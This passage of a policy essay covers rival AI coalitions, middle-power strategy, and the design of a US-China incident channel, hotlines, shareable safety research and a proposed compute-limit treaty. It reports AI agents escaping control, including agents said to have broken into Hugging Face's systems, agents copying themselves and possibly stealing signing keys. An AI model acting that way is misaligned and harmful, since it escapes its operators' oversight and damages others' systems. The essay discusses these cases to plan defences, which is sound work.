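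Siding with the United States doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same month the United States suspended the two countries' technology deal over unrelated trade disputes. Singapore, another founder, was one of five countries for which the United States tightened chip licensing in November 2026. The others included Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, all of which had signed the WAICO agreement. Qatar got its chip deal eight days after it signed in San Francisco, but it is also a rich customer that accepted strict conditions, so the deal can't be credited to membership alone.

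### Joining both

Joining both coalitions gives a country two sources of technology and a voice in two sets of discussions. Singapore is weighing whether this is worth the risk. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament in September 2026 that the government was considering an invitation to WAICO alongside its other partnerships, and that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either coalition (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026). Some lists now include Singapore as a WAICO member, but no government announcement seems to confirm it.

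*新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, covers the possible benefits and risks of Singapore joining WAICO, a China-led AI organization. Teo wants countries' AI rules to be compatible because conflicting standards would burden Singapore's companies. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian thinks membership would give Singapore more influence over standards if WAICO does real work and operates independently. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore, sees a chance to obtain technology the country can't develop itself and to rely less on the United States. Analysts also warn that joining could lead to American technology sanctions.

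Singapore has more to lose than Kazakhstan because so much of its economy depends on American technology companies. It also has more to offer, since it organises research meetings and joint tests that few other governments could run. A country with neither minerals nor technical expertise would be in a weaker position, because both powers could do without it.

Joining both coalitions doesn't guarantee access to chips or models from either. The United States can withhold chips, and Reuters reported that China is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. A country that already has a copy of an open-weight model could keep using it but might not get the next version.

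### Building a group of middle powers

Countries that don't want to rely on either power can work together. The best recent example is September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its 20 countries include seven that have signed the Pax Silica declaration (Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) and some that have not, such as Kenya and South Africa.

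A group of countries that includes neither rival power can call for mandatory testing or a new international institution without waiting for either one. Its members can also share the cost of testing. They could buy AI together and refuse any model that hasn't passed an agreed test, since a supplier can ignore one small health ministry more easily than twenty.

Their main weakness is that they don't control the technology, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI supercomputing power. The members also disagree. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates restrict political opposition at home, so they are unlikely to support a strict rule on surveillance, and the Call for Control does not include one.

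Middle powers can use this strategy while belonging to either coalition, so they give up less than it might seem. But they may yield when a larger partner objects.

### How states vote, sign and buy

Countries in the same coalition do not vote as a bloc. When the UN General Assembly voted on the members of its AI panel in February 2026, none of the eight other countries that had signed the Pax Silica declaration joined the United States in voting against. The only other country to vote against was Paraguay, which signed the declaration four months later. In 2024, the United States and China even supported each other's resolutions on AI.

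Countries also sign texts that favor different policies. In June, Estonia endorsed "pro-growth" regulation, and in September it endorsed mandatory testing before release. These positions are compatible if the tests are quick and predictable, but many American officials would dispute that. Governments often sign because they want to take part in the discussions, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of agreement.

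AI purchases are harder to track than coalition membership. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies turned to China for surveillance AI, a pattern years older than either coalition. Membership may therefore follow commercial and political ties more than it creates them. Open-weight models make these ties even harder to trace, because a company in Tokyo can run a Chinese model without its government signing or buying anything.

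### Does the rivalry harm safety?

Each coalition may develop its own tests and standards and share warnings only with its members. This could happen first in Southeast Asia, where Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar signed the WAICO agreement, while the Philippines and Singapore belong to Pax Silica. If an AI agent broke into a bank in Jakarta through a flaw that banks in Manila share, and Indonesia reported the attack only through WAICO, the Philippines might learn of it too late to protect those banks.

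Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that sharing information about risks across borders was already one of the most evident gaps. They recommend coordinated tests whose results other countries can compare and review. A rule against joining both coalitions would make that harder, because countries that belong to both are best placed to pass information between them.

So far, though, the harm is mostly a prediction. China has never belonged to the International Network, so testing was already divided before the coalitions formed. Chinese and Western experts still write standards together in the main international committee on AI. Qiao and colleagues' own report had contributors from Huawei and Alibaba as well as from the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. Neither coalition has published a safety standard that conflicts with the other's.

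A less obvious risk is that competition between the coalitions pushes safety off the agenda. According to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), the American government presents Pax Silica as a way to spread the economic benefits of AI and wants to promote the technology rather than constrain it. China also wants customers, and a government competing for members has little reason to demand that they test AI systems properly or stop their secret police from using the technology.

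The same competition gives some countries bargaining power. Helberg told Bloomberg that he chose Panama for the shipping project partly because its government was interested, but Panama also has leverage because about 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through its canal. During the Cold War, Egypt sought money from both sides for the Aswan High Dam. The United States withdrew its offer in 1956, after Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc and recognised communist China. The Soviet Union then financed much of the dam's construction, and Egypt became more dependent on it.

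On balance, having two rival coalitions threatens AI safety less than banning countries from belonging to both. Countries benefit from a choice of coalitions only while they remain free to choose. The ban would also be hard to justify on security grounds for most of what WAICO offers, such as a training course for hospital regulators. Washington has a better case for keeping advanced chips away from a partner that might pass them on.

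### Terms to settle before signing

A government invited to join a coalition should ask for the offer in writing, with amounts and dates. "Access to the full stack" could mean a large data centre or an introduction to a salesperson. The government should also ask whether membership would limit its choice of suppliers. If its hospitals run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, for example, it needs to know whether either side will object, and who would pay to replace the system.

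A country that joins a coalition can protect its safety work by keeping that work separate from its membership. When it signs, it can declare that it will share incident reports and test results with any country that needs them, except where secrecy is necessary. It can also state that its human rights law applies to every project on its territory. The Philippine government went further when it insisted that its own law apply at the industrial hub. With WAICO, the country should read the clauses on voting, payment and withdrawal before its parliament ratifies. With Pax Silica, it should remember that Washington can drop a non-binding promise of investment as easily as the country can leave.

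## Setting up a safety channel with a rival power

The United States and China lead rival coalitions, but each has good reason to warn the other when an AI system gets out of control. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. If AI agents broke into a government network in either country, officials there would probably suspect the other government first. An incident channel is a prearranged way to send a warning and get a reply.

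### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of them, since neither government had proposed anything else and neither can inspect the other's command systems. The two governments seem not to have held a second round of talks before Biden left office.

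At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much such channels would achieve. Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Holding a safety dialogue within trade talks is risky because a quarrel over tariffs could stall it, as happened to Britain's technology deal.

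Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American wording below is as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

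| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chinese officials didn't use the term in their own text. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so an officer in Beijing could reasonably conclude that an "SI incident" excludes today's AI agents. Negotiators could avoid the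 confusion by defining the term in the channel's rules. Alternatively, they could write "AI" in the rules, because the State Department's order to use the new term in its communications didn't apply to legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of a formal session. The news agency Yonhap had taken the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting. If so, the governments met their deadline,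 though a meeting of people who test models would be more useful than a conversation between two presidents.

The main result announced so far is an agreement, described by Bessent, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said the limit applied to "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, because a drone that selects its own target makes a military decision, but few commanders would call a single strike a major action. There seems to be no joint text to settle which version the leaders meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on basic AI safeguards but didn't describe them, and other coverage doesn't appear to confirm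 the agreement.

Most of the incident channel has yet to be put into practice. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Hotlines that worked and hotlines that rang

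Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American staff had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The line carried text instead of speech, which gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. Operators tested it every hour. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

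American officials have had less success with China. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador couldn't reach senior Chinese officials for hours. The two defence ministries later agreed on a telephone link, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's adviser on Asia, complained that the hotlines rang for hours in an empty room. In August 2022 China cut off several military contacts over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

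Faulty equipment doesn't explain these silences. Chinese officials may have lacked permission to speak until their leaders had settled on a position, and in 2022 they openly used silence as a protest. A new channel should therefore ask very little of the person who answers, for example only to confirm receipt, so that a duty officer can reply without a minister's approval.

Regular use would help too. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. A monthly drill would show each side whether the other answers at three in the morning. If a drill went unanswered, they would learn that the channel doesn't work before they needed it in a crisis.

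### What the channel needs

A safety channel first needs a definition of an incident. The White House didn't give one, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In earlier talks, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That standard could exclude an AI agent that disables a hospital, and officials would have to judge an event's importance before they understood it.

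A 1971 US-Soviet agreement offers a better model. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, officials could call before they knew the cause. An AI version could cover any event in which an AI system may be outside its operator's control and could either damage systems in the other country or be mistaken for an attack by a government.

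The two governments would also have to agree on which models the channel covers. Bessent has described a channel through which each side warns the other of serious incidents involving its own models. But if criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to attack American banks, the Chinese government may not know about it, and the warning would have to come from American officials. Either side should be able to report incidents involving any model.

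The definition of a reportable incident needs a threshold, or duty officers will receive so many messages that they stop reading them. Two levels would probably be enough. An urgent alert would cover an AI agent that is still active and has entered, or is about to enter, systems in the other country. The sender would have an hour to send it, and the receiver would have 15 minutes to acknowledge it. A routine notice, sent within three days, would cover incidents that are over but could happen again. These times are only examples, but negotiators should agree on specific limits, since an engineer can take "prompt" to mean an hour while a ministry takes it to mean a week.

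Each government also has to name an office with someone on duty at all hours who reads both languages and can reach the country's AI companies. That office needs a link to the armed forces. The American and Chinese militaries agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the civilian and military channels aren't connected, a general may prepare a response to a cyberattack without knowing that the civilian office has received a message explaining that it was an accident.

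The receiver needs a way to tell whether a message is genuine, particularly now that AI can imitate a familiar voice. A digital signature can provide one. The sender's computer uses a secret key to produce a code for each message, and the receiver checks the code with a matching public key that the two sides exchanged in person. Any change to the message makes the check fail. The secret key should stay on a device with no network connection, because an escaped AI agent might otherwise steal it. The signature proves who sent the message but doesn't guarantee that its contents are true.

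Finally, the two sides need rules on what the receiver may do with a warning. The receiver should be free to use it to protect its own systems and to tell the organisations at risk, but should need permission to publish it. Neither side should treat a warning as an admission of liability, or lawyers will delay warnings. Nobody can enforce a promise not to learn from a warning, so the sender should include what a defender needs, such as the network addresses the agent is using, and leave out how the model works.

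An unpatched software flaw is the hardest case, because an attacker would need the same information as the victim. The sender could first offer a way to block the attack, then describe the flaw once a repair is available.

### Testing the design on escaped agents

Suppose that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 had instead entered a cloud provider in Shenzhen.

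The provider's engineers would see a fast, skilled intrusion from American addresses. Staff at the developer in California might notice only that a test was using far more network traffic than it should. The first delay would come before the two governments had any contact, because an American duty officer can't report the incident until the company does. California's reporting law normally gives developers 15 days, which is far too long for this purpose. A working channel therefore depends on a domestic rule that companies report suspected escapes within about an hour.

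The duty officer would then send a signed message giving the addresses, when the test began, what the company was doing to stop the agents, and when the next update would come. Under the broader definition, the officer could call simply because the intrusion might have looked like a government attack. If the definition covered only national security threats, the officer might first spend half a day asking whether a cloud provider qualifies.

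Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt the message, since an intelligence agency that had been caught would also blame an accident. The sender can make the message more believable by including a prediction the receiver can check. If it gives the exact minute when the company will shut down its test servers, and the intrusion stops at that minute, Beijing has some evidence that the company controlled the source. This is not proof, because a spy agency could also stop on schedule. The prediction will fail if the agents have copied themselves to other computers, and the sender should disclose that at once if it happens.

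Hugging Face, where the real breach occurred, distributes models from both American and Chinese developers to users worldwide, so an intruder there could endanger people in China without accessing a computer in China. The threshold for an urgent alert should therefore cover breaches of services that both countries depend on.

The channel's main value is to reduce the chance that a government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. It wouldn't have prevented the breach, and it would do nothing about an escape that the company never noticed.

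### Safety research that rivals can share

Besides exchanging incident alerts, rival powers might cooperate on AI safety research. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of joint research depends on the subject. They ask whether the work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals.

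Verification research looks for ways to check a claim about an AI system without seeing all its secrets. For example, an inspector might want to confirm that a data centre is running an existing model and not training a new one. Both sides would need to trust the method, which gives them a reason to develop it together that most joint research lacks. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as the steps for testing a model before release, and knowing it does little to help anyone build a stronger model.

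Risk evaluations are harder to divide. For example, difficult hacking tasks can show that a model is dangerous, but a rival can also use them to train a model. The table applies the three questions to likely topics.

| Topic | Safer to share | Safer to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Designs for monitoring how chips are used | Locations of secret sites, known weaknesses in the monitors |
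| Protocols | Steps for testing, reporting and shutting down a model | Security arrangements at particular companies |
| Evaluations | How to report settings and uncertainty, signs that a model has recognised a test | Questions about weapons, working attacks, unpublished results |
| Control of agents | Principles such as limiting an agent's access | Training methods that also make agents more capable |

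The last row is the most debatable. A method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably improves safety, but it also makes them more useful to an army or a secret police force. Sharing such methods could still be worthwhile if the main fear is an accident that would harm both countries. Governments that care more about keeping their lead will share fewer of them.

### A staged agreement

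The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants the two powers to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. They would phase in the agreement and expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states.

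The final agreement would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model:

- Below 10^22 operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), developers would need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the coalition would have to approve and monitor the training.
- Above 10^24, it would prohibit the training.

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another on that scale.

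To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and place inspectors in data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one. Cheating with a single hidden cluster of this size would therefore be slow, but linking many of them would speed it up.

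The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods, because improved algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members could sanction countries that refused to join or, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project.

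For the plan to work, both governments must believe that superintelligence is a greater threat to them than the other government is, each must be able to use its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance, and other countries must eventually join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two powers paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

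The agreement's proponents concede that it has serious drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and authoritarian governments would gain some opportunities for abuse. The proponents accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Readers who think the risk is much lower will find the drawbacks far too great. Attempts to disrupt a forbidden project could also start the conflict that the agreement is meant to prevent. Smaller states would have to obey limits set by a council on which they had no vote, which is hard to ask of countries that have just called for a say in controlling frontier AI.

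Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist today. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant even in September to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An incident channel could still usefully test whether a staged approach is possible, because if the two governments can't answer a monthly drill, they have no basis for trusting each other's inspectors.

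### The case against talks

Some opponents fear that talks delay restrictions. A government that is behind can use talks to postpone them while its companies catch up, and officials who want a successful summit may hold back a measure that would spoil it. Recent evidence doesn't fit this fear well, because the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. It is better to keep export controls out of the channel altogether, so that neither side can demand concessions in return for responding to the other.

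Talks can also give the host prestige without giving the other side much. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Trump had gained little from three meetings with Xi this year. This is a fair criticism of summits, but duty officers can run a safety channel without them.

Intelligence gathering is harder to prevent. Each alert reveals what went wrong, how quickly the developer noticed and perhaps what its unreleased models can do. Meetings between experts let each side learn who works on what. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators were also suspicious before the September summit, arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. Short, standard messages reveal less, but they can't remove the risk. An urgent alert is usually still worth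 sending, since the victim of an intrusion will learn much of the same information from its own logs. Routine notices about incidents that never left the country are less clearly worth sending, and either side could reasonably leave them out at first.

The most serious objection is that leaders may wrongly believe they have dealt with a danger because they have a line to call about it, or because the other side has promised to keep humans in charge of its weapons. Nobody outside the Chinese or American armed forces can check that promise, so no commander should rely on it. But the two governments can test a channel with drills. Publishing how many drills each side answered, and how quickly, would make it harder for either government to present a line that goes unanswered as an achievement.

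Refusing to talk also carries risks, which would arise in the first hours of a crisis, when officials know least. An alert channel takes so little to set up and run that reducing this risk is enough to justify it. The case for broader talks is weaker and depends on whether they produce something both sides can check.

### Where human rights stand

Neither government mentioned human rights in what it published about the dialogue or the channel. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the "respect" underlying the relationship includes respect for each country's choice of social system, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Chinese officials are therefore unlikely to discuss surveillance in this dialogue.

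Making the channel conditional on better treatment of dissidents would probably end it without helping any of them. A warning that keeps a hospital running protects its patients' right to health, whatever government they live under. The United States can raise its objections to surveillance and censorship in other forums, including the UN, and should refuse to drop them in exchange for cooperation on incidents.

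The channel could also harm people's rights directly. Wang said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and the Chinese government could apply those words to a dissident who uses a chatbot to write leaflets. The definition of an incident should therefore exclude speech and political activity. Messages should contain technical data about systems but no users' names, and neither side should answer requests sent through the channel to identify someone. Engineers who report an escape also need protection. A Chinese researcher who tells a foreign colleague about a dangerous test may be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, so American officials should never say in an alert how they learned of an incident if that could expose their source.
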